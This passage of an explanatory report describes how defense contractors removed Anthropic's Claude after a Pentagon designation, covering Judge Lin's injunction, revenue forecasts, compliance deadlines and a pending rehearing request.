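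The best evidence that contractors acted comes from the first weeks of the dispute. Capital Brief reported that J2 Ventures' ten companies began replacing Claude during that time. In her August ruling, Lin treated it as undisputed that before her March 26 injunction, contractors using Claude in government work had begun to reassess their reliance on it and many were looking to end it. Trade associations told her that the government's actions had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray."

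The effect reached companies that did no military work. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon's designation did not require this, but the president had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

These examples show that many companies moved quickly, but not how many finished. Some may have slowed down after the injunction.

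The answer isn't clear from Anthropic's finances either. The company told the California court that the full restrictions would eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It made that forecast while seeking the court's protection, and the forecast covered the broad ban that Lin later struck down. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Growth in total revenue could also have hidden a loss of defense customers.

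There is no known public count of how many contractors reported using Claude, met the September 1 deadline or asked for more time. AFRL should have had a much better idea of these numbers, because its contractors had to report their use of Claude and certify that they had removed it.

The Pentagon had therefore probably removed almost all Anthropic software from its own systems by early October, apart from Mythos and any other exemptions. Among contractors, large companies had probably come closest to finishing, because many had started early and had legal departments to manage the process. Small subcontractors whose suppliers used Claude without telling them were the most likely to have missed something.

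### What contractors had to do after September

The ban continued after the September 29 removal deadline, and contractors that had taken Claude out of their Pentagon work could not put it back. Davies's order also covered future contracts, so a company signing its first defense contract in November could expect it to include the restriction.

Michael's September 3 post is the last known public statement to the whole defense industry. It is unclear whether the Pentagon or the Air Force sent contractors further instructions between October and early December. They had no pressing legal need to, because the appeals court in Washington had upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25. New guidance would still have been useful, especially on code that Claude had already written.

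Anthropic has requested a rehearing. If the court reversed its ruling, the Pentagon would lose the designation it relied on to keep Claude out of contractors' work. Any company whose contract already contained the restriction would still need to ask its contracting officer to remove it before using Claude again.
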